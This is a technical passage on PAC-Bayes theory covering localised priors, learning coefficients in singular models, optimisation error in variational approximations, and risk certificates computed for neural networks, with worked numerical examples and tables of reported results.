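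Write Δ for the excess risk, Δ_n for its empirical counterpart and g for Cλ²/(2n − λ), as before. On average over training sets, the usual argument gives

(λ − g) E ∫ Δ dρ ≤ E [ λ ∫ Δ_n dρ + K(ρ, π_β) ],

and the new divergence expands as

K(ρ, π_β) = K(ρ, π) + β ∫ Δ dρ + log ∫ exp(−βΔ) dπ.

We move β ∫ Δ dρ to the left. The only terms on the right that depend on ρ are then λ ∫ Δ_n dρ + K(ρ, π), which the ordinary Gibbs posterior minimises. Localisation therefore changes the bound and leaves the predictor as it was. Comparing with the best fixed distribution gives, for β < λ − g,

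E ∫ Δ dρ̂_λ ≤ (1/(λ − g − β)) log [ ∫ exp(−βΔ) dπ / ∫ exp(−λΔ) dπ ].

At β = 0 the numerator is 1 and the bound reduces to the earlier one. In a regular model the Laplace approximation applies to both integrals. The prior density at the best parameter cancels in their ratio, and the logarithm of the ratio is about (d/2) log(λ/β). With β = λ/4 the complexity is (d/2) log 4 at every sample size, and the rate is d/n. For C = 1, λ = n/2, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0033. Without localisation, the term (d/2) log λ alone would contribute 0.0128.

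Alquier proves a simpler version by using π_{λ/4} as both the prior and the comparison distribution, which makes the divergence zero. The mean excess risk under π_{λ/4} is at most 4D/λ, where D is Catoni's dimension from the derivation of the bounds. For a loss in [0, 1], the resulting bound is 12D max(2C, 1)/n. The same choice removes the logarithm from the slow rate, leaving √(D/n).

Localisation also helps in finite classes. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 predictors have an excess risk below 0.01. With C = 1 and n = 10,000, the localised prior gives the other 990 almost no weight, so the log 1,000 in Alquier's bound becomes log 10 and the bound falls from 0.0055 to 0.0018.

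Empirical versions replace R with r_n in the localised prior. They are usually tighter than the basic certificate, but they require calibrating two temperatures, and in 2021 Alquier knew of no application to neural networks. Catoni also assigns every posterior an effective temperature, which is the temperature of the population Gibbs measure with the same expected error. Estimating it from the data leads to a predictor that adapts to an unknown margin condition.

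### The link with mutual information

The average posterior ρ* is the prior that minimises the expected divergence, and the minimum is the mutual information between the data and the parameter drawn from the posterior. A localised prior approximates ρ* in a form we can analyse.

For example, we can estimate the mean of 10,000 observations whose true mean is 0 and noise variance is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the prior is uniform on [−1, 1] and λ = 5,000, the posterior for the mean is almost exactly Gaussian with variance 1/λ.

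| Reference distribution | Expected divergence of the posterior, in nats |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 3.53 |
| Localised prior π_{λ/4} | 0.38 |
| Average posterior ρ* (mutual information) | 0.20 |

Only the first figure grows with n when λ is proportional to n. Alquier remarks that most researchers missed localisation and that it later reappeared as mutual-information bounds.

### When many parameters give the same predictor

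Localisation removes log n but leaves d, and d can be a poor measure of complexity. If a predictor depends on ten parameters only through their sum, it has one effective parameter. A change of coordinates makes that obvious, but other kinds of redundancy are harder to remove. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) gives the example of a network with a single hidden unit, θ₁ tanh(θ₂x). If the true function is zero, either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero. The best parameters therefore form a cross, and at its centre the matrix of second derivatives of the risk is zero. Models with such redundancy are called singular.

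The prior mass of nearly optimal parameters is still well defined. For small t it behaves like

π(Δ ≤ t) ≈ constant × t^q × (log(1/t))^(m−1).

The exponent q is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. By integrating over t we obtain

−log ∫ exp(−βΔ) dπ = q log β − (m − 1) log log β + a bounded term.

In a regular model, q = d/2 and m = 1, so q generalizes half the number of parameters. If the prior density is positive at a best parameter, q is at most d/2.

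The table compares two excess risks under a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]².

| | Δ = θ₁² + θ₂² | Δ = θ₁²θ₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Best parameters | One point | Both axes |
| Prior mass of Δ ≤ t | 0.785 t | √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)) |
| The same at t = 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.056 |
| q and m | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 2 |
| −log ∫ exp(−βΔ) dπ at β = 5,000 | 8.8 | 2.7 |

The first mass is the area of a disc of radius √t divided by the area of the square. The second is the probability that the product of two uniform variables is at most √t in absolute value. Both models have two parameters, but the second model has about 700 times as much prior mass within 0.0001 of the best risk. Its localised complexity between β = 1,250 and λ = 5,000 is also smaller, at 0.55 nats compared with 1.39 for the first model.

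Bhattacharya and colleagues use elementary probability to derive q and m for any product of powers Δ = θ₁^(2k₁) ⋯ θ_d^(2k_d). Under a uniform prior, −log Δ is a sum of independent exponential variables with rates 1/(2k_j). Δ is very small only when this sum is very large, and the variables with the smallest rate are the most likely to make it so. So q is the smallest rate, and m is the number of variables with that rate. For θ₁²θ₂⁴, the rates are 1/2 and 1/4, so q = 1/4.

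Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities extends this to general analytic risks by guaranteeing changes of coordinates that turn the excess risk, piece by piece, into such a product. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* illustrates this with (x² + y²)z². Substituting y = xu gives x²z²(1 + u²) and multiplies the volume element by |x|. The factor |x| raises the rate for x from 1/2 to 1, while the rate for z stays at 1/2, so q = 1/2 and m = 1.

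The coordinates are hard to find. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, notes that exact values are known only for particular singular models and that there is no broadly applicable method. Kurumadani gives a formula for many of the non-singular points among the best parameters. The value at any such point is an upper bound on q, which is enough for a risk bound.

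### A finite-sample bound with q in place of d/2

Wang and Yang (April 2026) bring q into a PAC-Bayes bound for a fixed sample size. They assume a compact parameter set and their two-sided moment condition with constants L and b, which controls the excess loss in both directions. Their Theorem 5 uses a learning rate ω, which corresponds to λ = ωn here. For λ below n times the smaller of 2/L and 1/(2b), and with g = Lλ²/(2n), it gives with probability at least 1 − ε

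∫ R dρ̂_λ − R̄ ≤ (2/(λ − g)) [ −log ∫ exp(−(λ + g)Δ/2) dπ + log(2/ε) ].

This is the fast-rate oracle inequality in its log-integral form, and it holds at every n. Inserting the expansion of the integral turns the bracket into

q log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/ε) + C₀,

where C₀ does not depend on n. When λ is a fixed fraction of n, the leading term is of order q log(n)/n. The proof starts from the original prior and does not localise, so the logarithm stays.

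If λ = n/L is allowed, the factor in front is 4L/n. For squared loss with predictions in [−1, 1] and unit noise variance, L is 36 and the factor is 144/n. With q = 5 and n = 10,000, the leading term is 0.66, compared with a maximum possible excess risk of 4.

The bound can replace d/2 with a much smaller number, but the constant C₀ limits how much smaller. Wang and Yang work out two applications in which C₀ matters.

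### Matrix completion

In the first application, the learner observes noisy entries of a d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank r, chosen uniformly at random, and fits a product UV with H factors, where H is larger than r. The entries are bounded, and the prior density is bounded away from zero on a compact set. Wang and Yang compute q exactly. If H ≤ d₁ − d₂ + r, which is typical of a long, narrow matrix,

q = (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2.

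When a 1,000 × 20 matrix of rank 2 is fitted with 10 factors, q is 1,090, while half the parameter count is 5,100. A rank-2 matrix of this size has 2,036 free parameters, half of which is 1,018, so the eight extra factors add only 72 to q. Each extra factor combines a column of 1,000 numbers with a row of 20, and once the row is near zero, the column hardly affects the prediction.

The saving depends on the shape of the matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 fitted with 10 factors, q is 7,472, about midway between the value for a rank-5 matrix, 4,988, and half the parameter count, 10,000. The 2016 result on matrix completion uses a different prior, which shrinks unused columns, to get an added term governed by the true rank.

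(When H + d₁ + d₂ + r is odd and the matrix is nearly square, the formula in Wang and Yang's theorem is too small by 1/4 because of a sign slip. Their proof gives half a whole number in every case, so matrix completion is not an example of the more unusual fractions they mention. The value 1/4 for θ₁²θ₂⁴ is one.)

The authors describe their bounds as explicit and tight, even for highly singular models. That holds for the coefficient of log n but not for the remainder. The theorem states the remainder as being of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, and the appendix gives its main term as

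9(H − r + 2)²(d₁ + d₂ − r) log(2rd₁d₂).

In the 1,000 × 20 example, this is about 10 million. With 20,000 observations, one per entry on average, q log n is about 10,800. If L = 36, the remainder alone makes the bound about 74,000, although the squared error per entry cannot exceed 4. The bound is informative only with more than about 370 million observations. Without the remainder, the q log n term would still require more than 500,000 observations.

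Most of the 10 million is an artefact of the repeated changes of coordinates in the proof, each of which adds to the constant. A direct calculation of the log-integral does far better. Take a uniform prior on [−1, 1] for every entry of U and V, and suppose that the true factors lie well inside this range. As the comparison distribution, let the entries of the two true factors vary within δ of their correct values and the rows of the eight superfluous factors within δ of zero, and leave the superfluous columns free. This restricts 2,200 coordinates, and the mean squared error is at most 2.44δ². Choosing the best δ gives, for β above 450,

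−log ∫ exp(−βΔ) dπ ≤ 1,100 log β − 5,600.

At β = 20,000 the right side is about 5,300 nats. The coefficient 1,100 is within 1% of the exact q, so in this example the algebraic geometry improves the leading term only slightly but introduces a very large constant.

### ReLU networks

The second application is to fully connected ReLU networks. Wang and Yang assume that a smaller network generates the data, apart from noise, and use an upper bound on q that Nagayasu and Watanabe published in 2023. The bound implies that q is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network, however large the fitted one is. For example, if the smaller network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, it has 61 parameters, so q is at most 30.5. This holds even if the fitted network has 1,000 hidden units, in which case half its parameter count is about 6,000.

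Extra width adds an amount to the complexity term that does not grow with n, because a ReLU unit with a sufficiently negative bias outputs zero on every bounded input, and such biases have positive prior probability. But this amount increases with the number of spare units. If each of the 995 spare units is independently inactive with prior probability 1/4, requiring all of them to be inactive adds 1,379 nats, whereas 30.5 log n at n = 10,000 is only 281. The constant in the ReLU theorem, which Wang and Yang leave unspecified, includes this amount. The constant is independent of n but can depend on the size of the fitted network, so the theorem does not show that a wider network has an equally good bound at a given sample size.

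The assumption that the data come from a small ReLU network plus noise is also strong, and photographs and text do not satisfy it. If the smallest network that fits exactly is the full one, the bound on q is again half the parameter count.

### Watanabe's asymptotic theory

The learning coefficient entered statistics through Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which concerns Bayesian posteriors as n grows with the model fixed. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, gives two expansions for the log loss at λ = n. The negative log marginal likelihood is

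F_n = n r_n(θ̄) + q log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded in probability,

and the expected loss of the predictive distribution, which averages the densities p_θ under the posterior, is R̄ + q/n to leading order. The model may be wrong, provided that all best parameters give the same distribution.

The second expansion has no logarithm because the expected loss after n examples is the expected increase from F_n to F_{n+1}, and q log(n + 1) − q log n is about q/n. Localisation removes the logarithm similarly, by comparing the log-integral at two temperatures instead of two sample sizes.

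Watanabe tested the formula on 8 × 8 matrices of rank 2, using 200 noisy copies of the whole matrix. With six factors, q = 24, while the regular formula gives 30 even after allowing for the invertible changes of factors that leave the product unchanged. Over 200 trials the average excess loss was 0.117, close to the predicted 24/200 = 0.12. The Akaike information criterion, which relies on the regular formula, gave 0.150.

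These expansions are much more accurate than a PAC-Bayes bound when they apply, but they give no threshold for how large n must be, and they describe the predictive distribution rather than the integrated risk. Wang and Yang's log-integral bound holds for a stated n, confidence level and loss, but its constants are large.

For large networks, researchers estimate a local version of q around the solution that training reached. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that this estimate jumps at discrete moments during training, as new internal structure forms. It also notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. The local estimate also cannot replace q in a certificate, because it comes with no guaranteed upper bound and leaves the constant unknown.

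### Variational approximations in singular models

To keep the rate, the family F only needs a member close enough to the population Gibbs measure, as in the earlier fast-rate bound, so a mean-field approximation can work even when the posterior is shaped like a cross. Bhattacharya and colleagues analyse this kind of target, which uses the true risk in place of the empirical one. When the excess risk is a product of powers, they prove that the mean-field version of the log-integral is at most q log n plus a constant. The smallest divergence is then at most (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, so the approximation keeps the rate q log(n)/n.

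For Δ = θ₁²θ₂², the best product distribution reaches about ½ log β − 0.61, or 3.65 nats at β = 5,000, compared with 2.72 for the exact integral. This gap of 0.93 nats grows slowly, to 1.70 at β = one billion. Bhattacharya and colleagues use the dynamics of the standard coordinate-ascent algorithm in two dimensions to show that no product distribution can recover the missing log log n term.

Their theorem applies in the coordinates that make the risk a product, and a distribution with independent components in those coordinates may have dependent components in the original parameters. The theorem still applies to the original parameters of the network θ₁ tanh(θ₂x), because the change of coordinates transforms each weight separately. It does not carry over to matrix factorisation, where the changes of coordinates mix the parameters. The direct calculation for the 1,000 × 20 matrix still applies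 because its comparison distribution has independent entries, so the best mean-field approximation satisfies the same bound of 1,100 log β − 5,600.

Earlier studies worked out the asymptotic behaviour of the mean-field evidence lower bound for particular models, including Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines. No general formula exists for the coefficient that replaces q when a variational family is fitted in the original parameters. The coefficient cannot be smaller than q, because the mean-field value of the log-integral is never below the exact one. Any comparison distribution in the family gives an upper bound.

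## Computing the approximation and bounding optimisation error

The oracle inequalities for the variational approximation assume that the learner has found the best member of F. In practice a numerical solver stops short of it. Write

J(ρ) = ∫ r_n dρ + K(ρ, π)/λ

for the objective, and suppose the solver returns a distribution ρ_k in F with J(ρ_k) ≤ J(ρ̃_λ) + δ. The empirical bound holds for every posterior, so it covers ρ_k too, and its value is at most δ above the value for ρ̃_λ.

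For the oracle inequality, the upper line of the slow-rate proof gives

∫ R dρ_k ≤ J(ρ_k) + [f(λ, n) + log(2/ε)]/λ ≤ J(ρ̃_λ) + δ + [f(λ, n) + log(2/ε)]/λ.

The remaining steps do not change, so the shortfall adds δ to the risk bound. In the fast-rate proof it adds λδ/(λ − g), which is less than 2δ at λ = n/(C + 1).

Up to a constant, J(ρ) equals K(ρ, ρ̂_λ)/λ, so δ is the solver's excess divergence in nats, divided by λ. With d = 10 parameters and λ = 1,000, missing the optimum by 10 nats gives δ = 0.01. An excess of order d nats does not change the rate, whether it comes from the solver or from restricting the family. A rough solution is therefore enough, but the learner needs some guarantee that the solver's excess is of this order.

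### The objective for the 0-1 loss

Take a linear classifier with labels −1 and 1, and draw θ from the mean-field Gaussian N(m, diag(σ²)). The score y⟨θ, x⟩ is then Gaussian with mean y⟨m, x⟩ and variance s² = Σ_j σ_j² x_j². The classifier errs when the score is negative, which has probability Φ(−y⟨m, x⟩/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The objective is therefore

J(m, σ) = (1/n) Σ_i Φ(−y_i⟨m, x_i⟩/s_i) + (1/λ) { ‖m‖²/(2ϑ²) + ½ Σ_j [σ_j²/ϑ² − 1 − log(σ_j²/ϑ²)] }.

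The training error is a step function of θ, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Averaging over the Gaussian turns each step into a smooth S-shaped curve that a gradient method can follow. But this curve is concave on one side, so J can have several local minima. The curve is also nearly flat far from the boundary, so an example that is wrong by three standard deviations has about 1% of the influence on the gradient that it would have at the boundary.

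How serious this is depends on λ. For a spherical Gaussian of fixed width σ, each example's term has curvature in m of at least −0.242/σ², and the prior adds 1/(λϑ²). These bounds guarantee that J is convex in m only when λ is below about 4.1σ²/ϑ². Useful values of λ are usually in the hundreds or more.

Alquier and colleagues deal with this by deterministic annealing. They start at λ = 0, where the best Gaussian is the prior, and raise λ in small steps, starting each local search from the previous solution. The Gaussian is wide at first and narrows as λ grows, so the solver can follow a good minimum while the others appear, but that minimum is not guaranteed to remain the lowest. On Pima, a diabetes dataset, annealing gave a lower empirical bound on average than searches from random starting points. Their algorithm stops when the empirical bound begins to rise. This stopping rule chooses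 λ from the data, so the certificate needs the correction for a grid of temperatures.

### A convex objective from the hinge loss

Replacing the 0-1 loss with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩) removes the local minima. For θ drawn from N(m, σ²I), the quantity inside the maximum is a + bξ, where a = 1 − y⟨m, x⟩, b = σ‖x‖ and ξ is standard Gaussian. It is positive when ξ > −a/b, so the expected loss is

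∫_{−a/b}^∞ (a + bξ) φ(ξ) dξ = aΦ(a/b) + bφ(a/b),

where φ is the standard normal density.

This objective is convex in (m, σ). We can write θ = m + σξ, where ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. For each fixed ξ, θ is linear in (m, σ) and the hinge loss is convex in θ, so the loss is convex in (m, σ). Averaging over ξ preserves convexity, and the divergence terms ‖m‖², σ² and −log σ are also convex. The same argument works for a full covariance matrix Σ = CCᵀ if the solver optimises over C.

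Convexity depends on the choice of variables. At a = 0 the expected loss is proportional to σ, which is a concave function of the variance σ². Kumar, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimization Guarantees for Square-Root Natural-Gradient Variational Inference* that the usual parameterisations by the covariance or its inverse lose convexity even for logistic regression.

Convexity allows Alquier and colleagues to bound the shortfall in advance. Their Theorem 6.2 states that after k steps of an optimal convex solver, the oracle inequality for the hinge risk holds with the extra term

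LM/√(1 + k).

M is at least the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and L is the steepest slope of J within distance M of the optimum. If LM = 1, reducing the optimisation error term to √(d/n) ≈ 0.032 takes about 1,000 steps for d = 10 and n = 10,000.

The theorem needs a finite L, but the slope of −log σ is unbounded near σ = 0. The region around the optimum reaches σ = 0 whenever M is at least the optimal σ, so the solver needs a lower limit on σ. Alternatively, the learner can fix σ² = 1/n and optimise only the mean. Alquier and colleagues note that their oracle inequalities still hold for this smaller family and that the optimisation error then falls like 1/(1 + k)². For inputs of length at most 1 and M = 1, the standard bound for an accelerated solver falls to 0.032 after about 50 steps.

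M is unknown, but comparing J at the optimum with J at m = 0 shows that the squared length of the optimal mean is at most about 2λϑ². With λ = 316 and ϑ² = 0.1, M could be as large as about 8, which would raise the number of steps from 50 to 400.

### From hinge risk to classification risk

A small hinge risk is useful for classification because of an inequality that Alquier and colleagues take from Zhang. Let R* and R^H* be the lowest 0-1 and hinge risks that any function of x can achieve, linear or not. Then

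R(θ) − R* ≤ R^H(θ) − R^H*.

We can check this one input at a time. If label 1 has probability p > 1/2, the best output is 1, with an expected hinge loss of 2(1 − p). Any negative output has an expected hinge loss of at least 1, so its excess is at least 2p − 1, which is the excess 0-1 loss of predicting the less likely label.

The inequality transfers the rate, but the resulting bound on the classifier's excess risk over R* includes the gap between the best linear hinge risk and R^H*. Suppose every label is wrong with probability 0.1, so that R* = 0.1 and R^H* = 0.2. If the lowest hinge risk of a linear rule is 0.5, the bound guarantees only a classification risk of at most 0.4, even with unlimited data, although some linear classifier may achieve 0.1. Using a convex loss makes the optimisation error controllable but can introduce this kind of error, which more data or solver steps do not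 reduce.

### The 2016 experiments

Alquier and colleagues also tried the hinge loss on the seven datasets from their comparison with the exact Gibbs posterior. They chose the hyperparameters by cross-validation and split the data in half where no test set was provided. The table gives the test errors from the journal version, in per cent. The Monte Carlo column gives the errors for their sampler for the exact posterior, and the last column gives those for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of θ.

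| Dataset | Inputs | Mean field, 0-1 | Full covariance, 0-1 | Monte Carlo, 0-1 | Variational, hinge | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 7 | 31.0 | 21.3 | 22.3 | 19.5 | 21.6 |
| German Credit | 60 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.2 |
| DNA | 180 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| SPECTF | 22 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 21.4 |
| Glass | 10 | 34.6 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Indian | 11 | 48.0 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
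| Breast | 10 | 35.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The hinge approximation had a lower error than Monte Carlo on five datasets and a higher one on SPECTF. The paper gives two Monte Carlo errors for Indian, 26.2% and 25.5%, so on that dataset the hinge approximation is either slightly better or tied.

The authors link the hinge loss's advantage to the fact that the solver is not guaranteed to find the optimum for the 0-1 loss. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Monte Carlo method, which does not optimise anything, also had an error of 23.6% on DNA. The SVM's result shows that linear rules can do much better on DNA. The sampler may have failed too, or the chosen prior and temperature may have been poorly suited to the 0-1 loss.

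A rough calculation suggests that the high mean-field error on Breast came from the solver. The majority vote of a Gaussian over linear classifiers is the classifier at its mean, so an error of 35.1% at the mean implies an integrated error of at least 17.5%. Suppose instead that a spherical Gaussian is centred on a classifier with 1.1% error and its noise is a tenth as long as the mean. With ten parameters, its divergence from the prior is about 23 nats at the best prior variance. If the noise changes about 3% of predictions and λ is 200, the objective is roughly 0.011 + 0.032 + 0.115 = 0.158, which is below 0.175. So if training and test errors were similar and λ was at least 200, the mean-field family contained a better distribution that the solver did not find.

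The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. The paper reports no error bars, and with 400 test cases an error of 22% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, twice the difference between full covariance and Monte Carlo on Pima. The datasets are also too small to show how the methods behave with many parameters. The larger differences do show that the success of a variational approximation can depend heavily on the family, the loss and the solver.

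### Guarantees for stochastic solvers

Computing the full gradient of J becomes slow on large datasets. Alquier and colleagues had this problem in ranking, where the loss counts pairs of examples in the wrong order. The Adult dataset has 32,556 examples but about 194 million pairs to compare. They estimated the gradient from 50 random pairs at a time and reported convergence within seconds. They also computed the certificate at each iteration, which needs no correction when λ is fixed. Because the ranking objective is not convex, their solver was only guaranteed to reach a local optimum.

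For convex objectives, recent results cover stochastic solvers as well. At each step the solver draws θ = m + Cξ, estimates the gradient from that draw, and then handles the term −(1/λ) log det C separately with a "proximal" step. For a triangular C, this replaces each diagonal entry c with

½ (c + √(c² + 4τ/λ)),

where τ is the step size. The result is always positive, so the solver no longer needs a lower limit on the width.

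Vaidyan, Alacaoglu and Friedlander (2026) prove in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* that the expected shortfall of this method's last iterate after T steps is of order 1/√T if the learner fixes T in advance, and (log T)/√T otherwise. Earlier guarantees for this setting applied to a weighted average of all the iterates, but practitioners normally use the last one. The theorem allows the gradient noise to grow with the distance from the starting point, as it does in Gaussian variational inference.

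Vaidyan and colleagues apply their theorem to smooth log densities, but its conditions also hold for the hinge objective. For inputs of length at most 1, the hinge part of the stochastic gradient has a second moment of at most 2 for a diagonal Gaussian and at most d + 1 for a full-covariance one. The prior's part of the gradient grows linearly with the parameters. The theorem gives a stochastic counterpart to Theorem 6.2. It bounds the optimisation error averaged over the solver's random draws, and by Markov's inequality the error of a single run exceeds 20 times that average with probability at most 5%.

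The difference between 2 and d + 1 suggests that mean-field approximations are easier to fit. Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Nearly Dimension-Independent Convergence of Mean-Field Black-Box Variational Inference*, for smooth targets with strongly concave log densities. Their bound on the number of iterations grows like log d for a mean-field Gaussian, while existing bounds for full covariance grow like d. At d = 1,000 these factors are about 7 and 1,000, before constants. A larger family has a smaller approximation error, but it may leave a larger δ after the same amount of computation, and the certificate includes both.

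### How temperature affects the solver

These guarantees also depend on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the negative log density. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1 and a Gaussian prior, the curvature of −log ρ̂_λ lies between 1/ϑ² and λ/4 + 1/ϑ², so

κ ≤ 1 + λϑ²/4.

With λ = 1,000 and ϑ² = 1, this limit is 251. A lower temperature or a wider prior can therefore make the approximation harder to compute, even where that choice improves the risk bound. In Kim and colleagues' result, the number of iterations grows like κ².

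Park, Jang and Chen (2026), in *Acceleration and its Limits in Gaussian Variational Inference*, ask whether momentum can reduce this number of steps. With momentum, a solver that can compute Gaussian expectations exactly needs only about √κ log(1/δ′) steps to come within δ′ nats of the best Gaussian, a shortfall of δ′/λ in J.

Solvers usually have to estimate the expectations by evaluating the density and its derivatives at individual points. For that case, Park and colleagues construct targets that differ only in a small region in a hidden direction. A single evaluation rarely lands in the region, but the best Gaussian depends on where it is. They prove that, for a fixed accuracy, any algorithm needs at least

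κ exp(−c (log κ)^(3/4))

evaluations on some of these targets, for a constant c. No method can therefore guarantee a cost of order √κ from curvature limits alone. The result concerns very large κ. Even if c were 1, the bound would exceed √κ only for κ above about nine million.

Park and colleagues recover the faster rate when the curvature varies little and the solver reduces gradient noise. In their tests on posteriors from five real datasets, with 64 random draws per step, momentum sped up all but one of the methods.

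Natural-gradient methods instead rescale each step by the geometry of the current Gaussian, so they resemble Newton's method. Kumar and colleagues prove that one such method, which updates C, converges exponentially fast for smooth, strongly convex losses, assuming exact expectations and iterates that stay within fixed limits. Their proof does not cover the usual version, which updates the inverse covariance, but that version was often slightly better in their logistic regression experiments.

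*Convergence of projected stochastic natural gradient variational inference* (Guilmeau, Hendrikx and Forbes, 2026) shows that, with noisy gradients, fixed step and batch sizes bring the solver quickly to a neighbourhood of the optimum. For δ to disappear, the steps must shrink or the batches must grow. The neighbourhood may be enough for a risk bound if the objective there is within a few nats of its optimum.

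### Variational training of large networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so none of these results bounds δ for network training. Solvers have nevertheless improved greatly since 2016. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON, an optimiser that fits a diagonal Gaussian to the same objective J, multiplied by λ. At each step it draws weights θ from the current Gaussian and computes the loss gradient g there. It then estimates the curvature of the loss in each weight as

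g(θ − m)/σ².

For a quadratic loss, g changes in proportion to θ − m, and the average of this expression is exactly the curvature. IVON keeps a running average h of these estimates, uses it to scale the step in m, and sets the variance to 1/(λh + 1/ϑ²). *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) compares IVON line by line with Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, and finds that the two correspond closely.

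Shen and colleagues trained a 773-million-parameter GPT-2 language model with IVON and with AdamW, a variant of Adam, using nearly the same amount of computation for each. Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classifier was 77.5% accurate with IVON, 75.2% with AdamW and 76.6% with stochastic gradient descent. A diagonal Gaussian over hundreds of millions of weights is therefore practical to fit and can predict well.

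Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, used IVON to fine-tune two language models with seven billion parameters and then to train them by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Drawing several sets of weights at each step raised the average score on six benchmarks by 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points over the standard method. The standard errors of the individual scores were between 0.35 and 0.51, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. The bounds in the earlier sections do not apply directly to the reinforcement learning stage, because the model generates its own training examples. Venkatkrishna and colleagues describe λ = 10⁹ as common. With the roughly two million examples in their fine-tuning stage, that would be 500n, which gives a very cold posterior.

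IVON performs well on large models but may be unreliable on small ones. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds for a network with only 83 weights and 200 training examples, even after an exhaustive search over its settings. Convergence to a poor local minimum is harder to detect than divergence, because the learner can still compute a valid certificate without learning how much lower the objective could have been.

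## Bounds computed for neural networks, and when they say nothing

A neural network can have hundreds of thousands of weights, and a Gaussian posterior over them may be thousands of nats from its prior. At 5,000 nats, the Hoeffding version of the empirical bound allows a gap of about 0.20 between risk and training error, even with 60,000 training images. But trained networks usually make few training errors, and a bound that accounts for this can be much tighter.

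### The binary-KL bound

For two probabilities p and q, let

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The binary-KL bound, which Seeger introduced and Maurer tightened in 2004, applies to losses in [0, 1]. With probability at least 1 − ε, for all ρ at once,

kl(∫ r_n dρ, ∫ R dρ) ≤ [K(ρ, π) + log(2√n/ε)]/n.

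The learner knows everything here except ∫ R dρ, and the certificate is the largest value of ∫ R dρ that satisfies the inequality.

The proof follows the same steps as that of Catoni's bound, but with n kl(r_n(θ), R(θ)) in the exponent instead of λ[R(θ) − r_n(θ)], so there is no λ to choose. Maurer showed that for a fixed θ the expected exponential is at most 2√n. We average this over the prior, then use the Donsker-Varadhan formula and Markov's inequality to bound the average of kl(r_n, R) under ρ. Because kl is convex, Jensen's inequality turns this into a bound on the kl between the averages of r_n and R under ρ.

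Pinsker's inequality, kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives the square-root bound from the section on temperature. The inequality is very loose near p = 0. For small q, kl(0, q) = −log(1 − q) is about q, while Pinsker's lower bound is only 2q². The table compares the two bounds for n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and a divergence of 53 nats.

| Average training error | Gap, square-root bound | Gap, binary-KL bound |
|---|---|---|
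| 0 | 0.055 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

### Training a network on its own bound

Dziugaite and Roy used a bound of this kind as a training objective in 2017. They put a Gaussian over the weights, centred the prior on the random initial weights, and minimised the bound by gradient descent on the posterior's means and variances. One network had 600 hidden units and separated the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST. Its average training error was 0.028 and the divergence was about 5,100 nats. With 55,000 training images, these gave a bound of 0.16 on the error, while the test error was 0.034. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, credit this work with the first informative PAC-Bayes guarantees for deep networks.

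Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared several such objectives in a second 2021 paper, *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. On all ten MNIST digits, with priors that used no data, their best certificates were 0.316 for a fully connected network and 0.217 for a convolutional one. When they trained the prior's centre on half of the data, the certificates fell to 0.028 and 0.016.

Their results with data-free priors also show that a predictor with a lower certificate can have a higher test error. The fully connected network with the 0.316 certificate had a test error of 0.092. An objective closer to ordinary variational Bayes gave a test error of 0.029 but a certificate of 0.552.

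### The divergence as an area

For the Gibbs posterior itself, there is another way to obtain the divergence. Write e(γ) = ∫ r_n dρ̂_γ for the average training error at inverse temperature γ. Catoni's accumulation over temperatures holds for the training error as well as for the true risk, so

−log ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ = ∫_0^λ e(γ) dγ.

The log density of the Gibbs posterior at θ is −λ r_n(θ) minus the logarithm of the normalising constant. Averaging it over ρ̂_λ gives

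K(ρ̂_λ, π) = ∫_0^λ [e(γ) − e(λ)] dγ.

The divergence is therefore the area between the curve of average training error and its final value. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training error under ρ̂_γ. For the three classifiers from the first section, the curve falls from 0.173 to 0.102 by λ = 100, and the area is 0.73 nats, as in the table there. More than half of that area, 0.40 nats, comes from γ below 10.

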